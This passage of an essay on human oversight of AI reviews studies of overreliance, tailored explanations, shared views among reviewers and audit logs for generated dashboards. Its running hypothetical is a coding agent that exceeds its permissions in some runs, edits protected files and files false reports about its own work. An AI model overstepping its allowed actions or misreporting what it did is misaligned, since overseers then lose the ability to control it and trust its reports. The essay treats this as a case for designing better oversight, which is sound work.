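People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did change what people read. Many participants who had one skipped some of the evidence, and those who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less. Reviewers given a summary may well skip parts of the log behind it too.

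Warren and colleagues plausibly credit the evidence for participants' ability to spot bad verdicts, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment couldn't measure its effect. Its placement does seem to matter. In earlier studies, people clicked on links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time, whereas in this one all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Reviewers are therefore more likely to read the relevant lines of the log if the view displays them than if it only links to them.

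Explanations can also change people's impressions without a matching change in accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* by Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetes patients, first alone, then with an AI suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of added support. Wrong suggestions, before any support was added, led people to change 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right to wrong ones. Visual explanations made participants more satisfied and made the system seem more reliable. Showing the AI's confidence level had no significant effect on satisfaction, trust or perceived reliability, yet it is the only kind of support reported to improve accuracy in both the paper's abstract and its results section. The two sections are inconsistent about the other kinds, and with 18 people per group, all of these results are uncertain.

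Professional reviewers have more at stake than paid volunteers, but higher stakes may not make them better at catching an AI's mistakes. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested the effect of stakes on 52 people who diagnosed imaginary creatures from pictures, with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some participants read that the disease was mild and stood to lose a £1.50 bonus, while others read that it was life-threatening and stood to lose £4.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but went along with more of the AI's mistakes and was no more accurate. Johnson suggests that people who can't check their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure. Losing a few pounds matters much less than losing a professional reputation, but the result is a warning against relying on conscientiousness alone, since spending longer on a summary doesn't help a reviewer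 who has nothing to check it against.

### Adapting help to how people use it

More recent experiments have tailored the help people get to their behaviour. As an early step, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable through a session but had only marginal links to personality. A personality questionnaire would therefore be a poor way to identify people who overrely.

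Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, instead tested for overreliance directly. Participants had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines for as many alien patients as possible. The program occasionally showed a wrong AI suggestion to test whether the participant would accept it. In a first experiment with 147 people, two of these tests were enough to identify who was an overrelier with 92% accuracy.

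A second experiment, with 526 people, used the probes to choose what help to give. Overreliers got no suggestion when the AI was uncertain, while the others got one every time, usually before they had answered. The researchers compared this with three alternatives: giving each group the help meant for the other, always showing the suggestion first, and mixing the types of help at random.

Overreliers scored 3 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy with the tailored help, 3 points below it with the other group's help or with the suggestion always first, and 10 points below it with the random mix. Tailoring made no significant difference to accuracy for the other participants, or for all participants taken together.

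The gain for overreliers came under very favourable conditions. The AI in this experiment counted as uncertain exactly when its suggestion was wrong, so the program could withhold all the wrong suggestions and only those. If a view generator could detect its own errors this reliably, there would be little need for a reviewer.

The people who did not overrely rated the mismatched help as by far the most useful. Their rating was reasonable, since they worked faster with it (about 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51) and were not significantly less accurate. Tailoring also seemed to change their habits. They accepted 41% of wrong suggestions with the help designed for them, compared with 18% under the random mix. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis and think that people need to see varied help early to learn to check the AI. If they are right, a generator that adapts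 to a reviewer from the first day could make that reviewer less careful.

Two other projects had better overall results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program on 142 people's earlier decisions to choose when to give a full recommendation, when to give only an explanation, and when to let the person ask for help. The choice was based on the person's need for cognition, their knowledge and how certain the AI was. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who chose exercises for fictional patients were more accurate with this program than with any fixed type of help. Helping them learn was harder. A version trained for learning beat the version trained for accuracy only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

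*Adjust for Trust* (2025) adapted explanations to a person's current trust in the AI. The AI gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The study counted only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, which is sensible because someone who agreed from the start may have reached the same answer independently.

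These experiments are good evidence that the same help doesn't suit every person and every moment. They are weaker evidence for giving each reviewer a different account of the facts. Buçinca and colleagues' program responded to both the person and the AI's certainty, and their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The program also optimised for correct answers, which the researchers knew. Nobody has the correct answer to whether a coding agent should stay in use, so a generator of explanations for that decision would have to optimise for something else, and user ratings are the obvious candidate.

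According to Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca argues that rules such as the EU's AI Act assume a human decision-maker will reduce an algorithm's errors, and that this assumption can fail unless somebody designs the interaction carefully.

### Several defensible explanations of one decision

The same decision may have several explanations, and they may conflict. The argument for tailoring, however, rests on the assumption that an explanation has fixed content that a generator can express in different ways.

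Suppose a monitor flags any run in which the agent edits a protected file or contacts an outside server, and in one run the agent did both. To find out which action was responsible, you could remove each in turn and see whether the flag disappears. It doesn't, because the other action is enough to trigger it, so this method gives both actions a weight of zero. You could instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. Whichever action comes first triggers the flag, so each gets a weight of one half. Neither explanation is wrong, because they measure different things.

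In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of explanation methods disagreeing about the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen this disagreement. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

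The researchers defined several measures of disagreement. The simplest takes the k most important factors in each of two explanations, E₁ and E₂, and calculates what share of them the explanations have in common:

agreement(E₁, E₂, k) = |top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k)| / k

If two lists of five factors have three in common, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions of this measure also require the factors to be in the same order or to push the result in the same direction. In tests on four datasets, six explanation methods often disagreed with each other.

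Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. If specialists choose by habit, a view generator can give each reviewer a different explanation without anyone noticing. When explaining a violation, it might emphasize the customer's confusing setup to the engineering manager and the agent's disregard of a file lock to the auditor. Both explanations could be defensible, and sycophancy could easily determine which one each reviewer gets.

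*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. This might spare reviewers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The approach also requires control over the model's training, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

The research has since moved from lists of factors to explanations in ordinary language, which are easier to read but harder to check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities: plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent), utility (whether it helps them do something) and faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output). Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive but unfaithful. Faithfulness in this sense is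 a stricter standard than matching the record. A log can show that the agent edited a file and what reason it gave, but that reason may not be what caused the edit.

### Explanations that make a bad model look good

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can closely reproduce a model's outputs and still hide the model's biases. In a study with domain experts, misleading explanations led participants to trust a problematic model.

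An explanation can match a model's behaviour and still mislead when two factors usually occur together. Suppose the runs for the account manager's customer were mostly at night. "The agent exceeds its permissions at night" would then fit the log almost as well as "the agent exceeds its permissions on runs for this customer". A reviewer who read the first version might restrict the agent to office hours and leave the customer exposed.

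Lakkaraju and Bastani designed their explanations to mislead, and they did so before today's language models existed. A current view generator could mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. If its developers tune it on ratings, they reward explanations that people find clear and satisfying, and a simple wrong reason can be both. The three-reviewer case is harder because each reviewer would see a different explanation and might not know that the others existed.

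### One person at a time

In nearly all of these experiments, each participant saw one version of the explanation, made a decision alone and never had to defend it to somebody who had seen another version. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, and the tasks had known answers.

People who try out oversight work want contact with each other. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three experts, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. The experts then discussed what would have helped and drew their ideal screens. One of their four main requests was a way to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. The workshops didn't measure whether such discussion led to better decisions.

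Researchers could run an experiment closer to the three-reviewer case by giving each person in a group of three a different explanation of the same system and having the group decide whether to keep it. They could then compare these groups' decisions with those of groups whose members all saw the same explanation.

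## What reviewers must see in common to understand each other

Suppose the three reviewers meet to decide about the coding agent, each looking at their own view. "The spike in week one worried me too," says the engineering manager, meaning the 24 violations at the left end of his chart. The auditor's screen shows 3% and the account manager's shows 30%, but neither view is broken down by week, so they can't see what he is referring to. If the auditor asks for a chart of the weekly violation rate, it will show a flat line at 3%, and the engineering manager will seem to have made up the spike.

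Somebody will probably notice that mix-up. One that is harder to notice happens if the account manager says the violation rate is too high to ignore and the auditor agrees, but she means 30% and the auditor means 3%. They agree on the wording, but not on how bad the problem is or what to do about it.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that the others know it

Take the fact that the agent exceeded its permissions in 30% of its runs for one customer. The reviewers could be in any of three positions:

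- Private knowledge: only the account manager knows it.
- Shared knowledge: all three know it, but they don't know whether the others do.
- Common knowledge: all three know it, all three know that they all know it, and so on without end.

The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate without an explicit agreement. If E(p) means that everyone in a group knows p, a standard way to write common knowledge is:

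C(p) = E(p) and E(E(p)) and E(E(E(p))) and so on

Nobody works through an endless list in their head, but a public event can make doing so unnecessary. If all three reviewers are looking at the 30% on a wall screen, each can see that the others see it. If the account manager emails the figure to each colleague separately, all three know it, but the auditor can't tell whether the engineering manager knows it.

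The difference affects what people's remarks mean. Suppose the engineering manager recommends keeping the agent. If the auditor knows that he has seen the 30%, the recommendation means he has considered the troubled customer and still wants to go ahead. Otherwise, he may never have heard of the problem, and the auditor can't tell whether to argue with him or inform him of it.

A common view is one that all the reviewers have seen and that each knows the others have seen. Full common knowledge would also require each reviewer to know that the others know this, and so on without end, but reviewers rarely need more than the first two levels in a meeting.

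### How people check that they have understood each other

Psychologists who study conversation use the term "common ground" for what people can take for granted when they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, and gives the example of two pianists who have to play the same Mozart duet and keep in time with each other. People add to their common ground through grounding, the process of establishing that they have understood what somebody just said.

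To check that they understand each other, one person says something, such as "the spike in week one", and the other gives evidence of having understood it, with a nod, a question or a sensible next remark. If the auditor asks "which chart?", the engineering manager can explain that he means the number of violations, not the rate.

People stop checking once they think they understand well enough for their purposes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant. They need less confirmation if one of them will be at the bar anyway, because it then matters less whether the other is on time. Reviewers deciding whether to keep an agent should want a lot of confirmation. But people also try to keep their joint effort low, and asking three colleagues to define every number is tiresome.

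Reviewers may also check that they agree on some things more carefully than on others. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people planned the layout of a bank. A shared space for writing their report helped them remember the arguments for their solution, but made no significant difference to how well they remembered the solution itself. The suggested reason is that people without the shared space took care to agree on the solution but accepted the arguments unless somebody objected. Reviewers with separate views could similarly agree on a verdict but have different ideas of why they reached it.

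*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) describes three sources of common ground, which is what a speaker can safely assume a listener knows. The sources, taken from earlier work by Clark and Marshall, are what people can both see, what has already been said in the conversation, and membership in the same community, such as a profession with its own jargon. An auditor, an account manager and an engineering manager share little professional jargon, and separate views take away most of what they can all see. They have to rely on what they say to each other, so they must put into words everything on their screens that matters.

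### Identical screens at Xerox PARC

Designers of meeting software faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a computing laboratory, built an experimental meeting room called Colab, where two to six people each had a networked computer. They wanted software that worked like a chalkboard, so they began with a rule called WYSIWIS, short for "What You See Is What I See". Under the strict version, everyone sees exactly the same image and can see where anyone else is pointing.

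In *WYSIWIS Revised* (1987), Stefik, Bobrow and colleagues concluded that the "what you see is what I see" rule was "crucial, yet too inflexible when strictly enforced". They described four ways to relax it, and each has a counterpart in generated views.

The rule that everyone sees the same thing, known as WYSIWIS ("What You See Is What I See"), can apply to only part of the screen. Applied strictly, it would rule out private windows and show everyone's cursor to everyone. People found the extra cursors distracting, so Colab's sketching tool showed each person only their own cursor and any cursor someone was using to point. Reviewers could similarly have a shared area on the screen and a private area for their own questions.

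Reviewers may be looking at the system as it was at different times. The sketching tool sent lines and text to the other screens only after the person had finished drawing or typing them. With generated views, the gap can be days. If the auditor generates a view on Monday and the account manager generates one on Thursday, the agent will have made about 85 more runs in between, even at week 4's slow pace. Each view should therefore show the date of the latest run it includes.

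A subgroup of reviewers can share a view that others don't see. The auditor and the engineering manager might look at figures for all customers, which the account manager may have no right to see. That restriction is reasonable, but it means they can't use those figures to explain their decision to her.

Relaxing congruence of view lets people see different images of the same thing. The differences in Colab were small, such as a shrunken window, grey shading on an item that a colleague had selected, or recent changes highlighted for whoever asked to see them. The underlying text and drawings were the same for everyone. Two generated views can differ in their queries, measures and wording, a far greater relaxation than the PARC researchers had in mind. Such views often relax the other three constraints as well.

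The researchers also proposed ways to bring people back together. A shrunken window would flicker when somebody changed its contents, and windows would have labels so that people could refer to them by name. A special pointer would open the same window on everyone's screen. A review tool could do something similar with a button that sends the engineering manager's chart to his colleagues, so that they can at least see the spike he is talking about. The researchers based their proposals on their own use of the software and on thought experiments, and said that a reliable evaluation would take further work.

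### What went wrong with Cognoter

Much of that experience came from Cognoter, a Colab tool for planning a presentation. Participants typed in ideas, linked them in order, and turned them into an outline. The first version kept the contents of shared windows the same on all screens, but its designers hadn't worked out how to handle the windows' positions.

Stefik and colleagues describe several problems that followed. If a participant closed a window to clear space, it came back as soon as someone else changed it. If a participant enlarged a shared window, it grew on every screen and could cover a colleague's private work. The remote pointer was worse for conversation because it marked a position on the screen, and the same window could be in different places on different screens. A person could point at one item while a colleague saw the arrow on another, so they could end up talking about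 different things even though the content was identical.

In *Design for Conversation* (1991), Tatar, Foster and Bobrow reported serious breakdowns in conversation among groups using the tool. They blamed a "parcel-post" model of communication, in which one person packs up a message and another receives it. In ordinary conversation, the listener helps shape the message while the speaker is producing it, by looking puzzled, finishing a sentence or pointing at the board. Software that delivers finished items gives the listener little chance to do this.

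A bespoke view is also a finished item that only one person receives. The account manager can question her tool about her 30%, but her colleagues can't see the exchange, so they hear only her conclusion.

### Three experiments with a puzzle

The PARC work identified the problem but didn't measure how much it matters. Gergle and colleagues measured this with pairs of students solving puzzles. The Helper could see the finished pattern, while the Worker had the pieces and had to arrange four of them to match it. They sat in separate rooms and talked over an audio link. Some puzzles used plain-coloured pieces, and others used tartan ones that were hard to describe.

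Each experiment changed what the Helper could see of the Worker's progress:

| Experiment | Helper's view of the work area | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 pairs) | Immediate | 51.3 seconds |
| | Three seconds late | 69.0 seconds |
| | None | 74.6 seconds |
| 2 (32 pairs) | Same orientation as the Worker's | 37.1 seconds |
| | Flipped and rotated | 85.9 seconds |
| 3 (24 pairs) | Whole area | 54.5 seconds |
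| | Space of four pieces | 59.1 seconds |
| | Space of one piece | 67.6 seconds |
| | None | 92.4 seconds |

In the first experiment, an immediate shared view cut the time by about 30%, but a three-second delay removed most of that benefit. The shared view helped most with the tartan pieces. With an immediate view, tartan puzzles took hardly any longer than plain ones, because the Worker could pick up a piece and the Helper could see whether it was the right one. Without it, the pair had to agree on a description of each pattern.

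The second experiment is the closest to the three-reviewer case. The Helper saw the work area and the target flipped and turned by 45, 90 or 135 degrees, so the picture contained the same information in a different arrangement. The pairs took more than twice as long. Phrases like "to the left of" no longer meant the same thing to both partners, and they used fewer of them. One Helper resorted to saying "keep going" seven times while the Worker moved a piece around. In another part of this experiment, some Helpers saw only snapshots that the Worker chose to send, which slowed pairs much more when the views were rotated than when they matched.

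The third experiment separated grounding from situation awareness, which means knowing how far a task has got and what should happen next. When Helpers saw only a small part of the work area, the pairs used about as many spatial phrases as before but made more remarks about progress, such as "ok, done". In the rotation experiment, the pairs used fewer spatial phrases but didn't make more remarks about progress. A shared view therefore seems to help people in two ways, and a change to the view can disrupt one while leaving the other mostly intact. The separation wasn't perfect, because the smallest view may also have made it harder to agree on where a piece should go.

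These results can't be used directly to predict how many minutes a review meeting would lose. People solving a puzzle together need spatial words, but reviewers can say "45 of the 60 violations" and be understood whatever their screens look like. The participants also worked in pairs and had no reason to disagree.

Reviewers have a harder task in one respect, though. The Helper could compare the Worker's arrangement with the finished pattern and see any mistake, so a misunderstanding mostly just slowed the pair down. Reviewers have no finished pattern to check against, so the account manager and the auditor could agree that "the rate" is too high and never find out that they meant different rates.

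### When one partner is an AI

People who lose a shared view often talk more to make up for it. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether this also happens when a person works with an AI model. They had 40 people solve similar puzzles with GPT-4.1 over text chat, choosing four pieces from 24. Half the pairs had a shared view of the work area. In each group, the person was the Helper in half the pairs and the Worker in the other half.

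Pairs with a shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. But pairs without one did not write significantly more, and they made fewer requests for clarification and corrections. When one participant asked whether a piece was in the right place, the model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next instruction. In another exchange, a participant corrected the model on the rotation of a piece, and the model made the same mistake with that piece in the next puzzle.

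GPT-4.1 was an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may check more often. The result is still a warning for a reviewer who asks a view generator what a colleague meant by "the spike in week one". Without access to the colleague's screen, the generator can only guess, and it may give a fluent answer without checking which chart he was looking at.

The participants found one good way to avoid confusion. Many of them copied the model in referring to pieces by number, such as "ID16". A number doesn't describe what a piece looks like, but it refers to exactly one piece and doesn't change when somebody rearranges the screen.

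Studies of teams suggest that misunderstandings can last for days. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a team whose members thought they shared an objective but differed slightly on priorities, what counted as success, or what to do next, and often didn't notice until their next meeting. People who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which left no lasting record.

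*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) suggests that private AI sessions can add to this problem, because teammates may not see what went into them. In one team, Claude drafted a hypothesis summary that used "acronyms without any context", and other members found it hard to understand. Another team described AI as a multiplier for personal work but not for teamwork. When asked what they would change, none of the teams asked for a stronger model. The researchers hypothesize that AI sessions draw attention away from the shared workspace, and they propose testing this by comparing how much people talk to each other in teams with and without AI.

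### What people read from a shared layout

A shared screen can also carry information that nobody has put into words. In *From Artifacts to Coordination*, Gautam, Webb and Jasim (2027) watched seven groups of three strangers plan a holiday on an online canvas, where they could put notes, pictures and videos anywhere. Each person could scroll and zoom independently, but items stayed where people put them.

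The groups began to communicate through where they placed things on the canvas. They kept agreed plans near the centre and left tentative ideas at the edges. In one group, a participant who hardly spoke placed pictures of Bondi Beach and a water jetpack next to the plan that the other two were working on. The other two noticed the pictures, liked the idea and added it to the itinerary. In five of the groups, one person gradually became the main organiser of the canvas, and in all seven, the person who had done the most organising volunteered to present the plan.

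People could still use position to convey meaning under a relaxed form of WYSIWIS ("what you see is what I see"), because they could look at different parts of the canvas without moving anything on it. A generator that creates a new layout for each reviewer would remove that stability. The auditor might put the 12 false reports at the top of a page to show that they matter most, but the engineering manager's tool might move them to the bottom because he had asked about trends. He would have no way of knowing that the auditor had chosen their position for a reason.

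Gautam and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents could disrupt coordination if they rearrange a canvas without showing why. The researchers recommend labelling such changes as the system's and letting people reject them. However, they didn't test an AI agent, and their participants were planning a holiday, which is much less contentious than judging a system that a colleague is responsible for.

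### Cooperating without seeing the same thing

The evidence so far favours showing everyone the same screen, but people with different jobs cooperate all the time without seeing things in the same way. Gergle and colleagues give the example of two fighter pilots who can converge on a target even if one sees it through the cockpit window and the other on radar. The difference becomes a problem if only one pilot can distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Views can differ as long as they all support the distinctions that the task requires.

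Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer gave a broader account of such cooperation in *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989). They studied the early decades of a zoology museum at the University of California, Berkeley, which depended on professional scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. These groups wanted different things from the same animals. A trapper could earn money from a specimen, while the museum's director wanted evidence about how species adapt to their environment.

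The director needed collectors to preserve each animal properly and record where and when they caught it, but the groups didn't have to agree on what a specimen meant. Star and Griesemer called things like these specimens boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing.

The best argument for bespoke views is that the auditor, the account manager and the engineering manager have different jobs, and a single screen might serve none of them well. *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (Wang and Lu, 2025) proposes a design in which one shared, persistent task plan can appear as a chat thread, a diagram, a board or a dashboard, depending on what the user needs.

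A view that a model regenerates at each request doesn't meet Star and Griesemer's condition by itself. If the engineering manager asks his question again tomorrow, he could get a different chart because of new runs, a new model version or chance. "My chart" would then no longer refer to the one he described in the meeting. The word "violation" may also change meaning between views, since one view could count runs and another could count edits.

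The record is a much better candidate. Run 1,482 is the same run whether the auditor sees it as one of 60 violations, the account manager as one of her customer's 45, or the engineering manager as part of the total for week 3. For the record to work as a boundary object, every figure in each view would need to link to the numbered runs behind it, use a fixed definition of a violation, and state the period it covers. The reviewers could then disagree about what run 1,482 shows and still be sure they were discussing the same run.

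There is some evidence that people already use stable material in this way. One interviewee in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) described understanding about 90% of what colleagues said and asking an AI tool about the rest. The tool could look up the answer in the team's code repository, which the colleagues also used. The tool's answers were a private view, but they helped the interviewee understand colleagues because both sides could go back to the same source. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't show whether the tool's answers matched what the colleagues meant.

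Saved dashboards fall in between. A chart with a name, a visible query and a refresh time has a stable definition even when its numbers change, so a reviewer can refer to "the weekly rate chart, as of Monday". An answer in a private chat usually has no such name.

Boundary objects solve only part of the reviewers' problem. The trapper and the museum director never had to reach a joint verdict on a specimen, but the reviewers have to make one decision about the agent, and it is hard to combine evidence that only some of them have seen. A stable reference also doesn't create common knowledge. All three reviewers could open run 1,482 in their own views, read that the agent had misreported what it did, and still not know whether the others had read it. To find out, they would have to tell each other or look at the run together, which is one reason to consider a panel that appears on every reviewer's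 screen.

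## Reconstructing and verifying what each reviewer saw

Suppose the three reviewers let the coding agent stay in use with extra safeguards, and two months later it overwrites files at the account manager's customer. The company asks an outside investigator to find out how the reviewers reached their decision. She can open run 1,482 and any other run in the record, but the reviewers worked from three generated pages, and perhaps nobody kept them.

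### A test for auditability

Financial auditors have to document their work for a stranger like her. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires enough documentation for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026, but the earlier version already included this test.

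The same idea works for reviews of AI systems. A review is auditable if a competent outsider could establish the following from what the reviewers left behind:

- what they reviewed
- what each of them saw
- why their decision followed

AS 1215 doesn't separately require a record of what the auditor saw, because in a financial audit this hardly differs from what the auditor inspected. An auditor who checks a sample of invoices has to identify them, for example as every 40th invoice starting with number 452. Anyone who pulls those invoices next year will see the same thing, but an investigator who repeats the engineering manager's question then may get a different chart.

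Other parts of the standard carry over more easily. Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions, and document disagreements within the team and how they resolved them. They must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, they can't delete anything, and anyone who adds something must give their name, the date and the reason. An oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove that someone did work the file doesn't show. Under that rule, the engineering manager couldn't fill a gap in the log by recalling that he had also looked at the violation rate.

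The PCAOB wrote these rules for audits of company accounts, and nobody has to follow them when reviewing a coding agent. They are still a useful model because the PCAOB also had to deal with professionals who remember their own work as better than it was.

### Why the record is not enough

Strittmatter (2026), in *Interfaces are cattle, not pets…*, doesn't save his generated dashboards because his questions change a little each time, and it is easier to generate a new view than to adjust an old one. He once spent a lot of time polishing a dashboard for his personal finances and never opened it again. He answers the objection that throwaway views will be inconsistent by saying that the data layer stays consistent and is the source of truth. Companies could also supply approved charts and tables for the AI to use, and he doesn't think it matters much if one view has a line chart and the next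 has bars.

This is convincing for personal finances or a quick question about sales. But Strittmatter makes an exception for mission-critical work and for results that someone must be able to reproduce. Deciding whether an AI system may stay in use usually involves both.

The investigator needs to find out what the reviewers knew, but the record shows only the information available to them. The engineering manager had seen only a line falling from 24 violations to 6. If the investigator sorts the violations by customer, she will find the 30% rate within seconds, and she could easily conclude that he ignored an obvious warning. Without a saved view, he can't prove what he saw. If he had seen the 30% rate and now denied it, no one could prove he was lying.

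### Saving the inputs or saving the screen

To replay what a reviewer saw, an organisation can save the view itself, or save the inputs to the view generator and regenerate the view later.

Regenerating a view is harder than it sounds because it requires all five inputs to V = g(R, q, p, m, ε). The question q is easy to save. If people can only add to the record R, the number of the last run is enough to identify its state. The profile p changes with every conversation, so somebody has to save a copy when the view is generated.

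The model m is harder to keep because most organisations rent their models, and a provider can update or retire a model without leaving its customers a copy.

Chance, ε, is also hard to reproduce. A fixed random seed and a temperature of 0 help, but a hosted model can still give different answers because its arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server is handling. If a view involves 20 independent choices of wording or layout, and each has a 95% chance of coming out the same way, the whole view will be identical only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

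Without some trace of the original view, an investigator can't tell whether a regenerated view matches what the reviewer saw, even when it does.

Saving the finished view avoids these problems, but a screenshot isn't enough for an interactive page. Suppose the engineering manager's page had a second tab that listed the 12 false reports. A screenshot of the first tab would suggest that he had no access to them, while a copy of the page's code would suggest that he had seen them. Only a record of his clicks would show whether he opened the tab. A saved link to a live dashboard isn't enough either, because it will show the current numbers instead of the ones the reviewer saw.

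Views built from a fixed catalogue of components, as in Google's A2UI, are easier to save. An organisation that keeps the agent's message and the right version of the catalogue could redraw the view without a model.

The two methods answer different questions:

| The investigator's question | Saved inputs | Saved view |
|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen? | Only if regeneration gives the same result | Yes |
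| How did the tool calculate the 75%? | Yes, if they include the query | Only if the query was on the screen |
| Would a different profile have changed the view? | Yes, if the model still exists | No |
| Did the reviewer open the list of runs? | No | Yes, if it includes clicks |

For important decisions, an organisation should therefore keep both. Even a perfect replay shows only what was on the screen, and the reviewer may not have read all of it.

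### What a log entry needs

The table below is an invented log entry for the engineering manager's view.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 29, 14:05 to 14:11 |
| Reviewer | Engineering manager, responsible for the team that operates the agent |
| Decision | Whether the coding agent may stay in use |
| Record | Runs 1 to 2,000, all customers |
| Question, word for word | "Is the problem with permissions going away?" |
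| Profile | Version 12, saved copy attached |
| View generator | Model and version, standing instructions, component catalogue, temperature |
| Query | Number of runs with at least one forbidden action, by week |
| View | Line chart with the values 24, 18, 12 and 6, captioned "Down 75% since week 1", saved copy attached |
| Actions | Pointed at week 1 to see its value, opened no runs, asked no further questions |
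| Colleagues' views seen | None |
| Conclusion and reason | Keep the agent: "Violations have fallen every week." |

The view contained neither the number of runs nor the violation rate, so nothing on the screen could have corrected the reviewer's impression. The query counted runs, not individual edits, which settles one possible argument about the word "violation". The reviewer formed his opinion before seeing the 30% figure. If he later saw it in the meeting, a further entry should show that and whether he changed his mind.

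The reviewer should write down the reason for his decision himself, when he makes it. A model that drafts the reason afterwards from the saved view could produce a sensible one that he never had.

### How radiologists save a display

For decades, medicine has had a standard way to save a display. Radiologists rarely look at a scan as it came from the machine. A CT scan measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. The range is too wide for the eye to make out every shade, so the radiologist chooses a "window" of values to spread between black and white.

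The choice of window can determine what is visible. With a window from −160 to 240, a common setting for soft tissue, everything below −160 is black, so healthy lung at −800 looks the same as a faint haze at −600, which might be a sign of disease. With a window from −1,350 to 150, the haze stands out. Two doctors using different windows can look at the same scan and honestly disagree about whether it shows anything.

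DICOM, the international standard for medical images, defines a small file called a presentation state. It identifies the image and stores the window, zoom, rotation, cropping and any arrows or notes, without copying or changing the image. A colleague who opens the image with the presentation state sees the same display and can then choose a different window. DICOM also specifies how screens should turn grey values into brightness, so that images look similar on different monitors.

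Reviewers of AI systems need the record kept separate from the display, just as radiology keeps the image separate from the display. But radiologists have an easier task because a window is a fixed formula that any compliant program will apply in the same way in ten years' time. "Summarise the incidents for an engineering manager" is not a fixed formula, so the saved display would have to include the finished words and numbers.

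A presentation state also exists only if a person or program saves it. Even then, it doesn't prove that the radiologist looked at that display before writing the report. A review tool would have to save each view automatically and link it to the decision.

### Audit trails for language models

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of this general kind for the whole life of a model. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was live, what instructions it had and who approved it, but these details are often scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

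Their design has three layers. In the first, small programs capture events such as training runs, deployments and changes of settings as they happen. The second is a store that keeps the events in order and only allows additions. The third lets auditors search the events, compare versions and check that nobody has altered the log.

Human decisions go into the same log as technical events. An approval, for instance, includes who gave it, why, what it covers, any conditions, and links to the evidence. The log also has events for waivers, which allow an exception to a rule, and attestations, in which somebody vouches for something such as the data's licensing.

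To make tampering visible, the log uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and it should be practically impossible to find two files with the same code. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

If somebody edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 51 builds on, so a program that recalculates the chain will find the break.

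A hash chain alone won't stop an insider with full control of the log from editing entry 50 and recalculating every hash after it. It also won't reveal that someone has deleted the most recent entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures or lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, and an organisation that expects disputes should treat this as essential.

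The proposal comes closest to addressing bespoke views when it suggests logging access to the exported evidence, which would create a second record of who inspected what and when. That record would show that the engineering manager opened the agent's logs on day 29, but not that he saw a falling line. The trial software stores hashes of the model's requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a saved view is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost view from it. The format allows extra fields for particular industries, so an organisation could add a "view shown" event with the fields in the table above.

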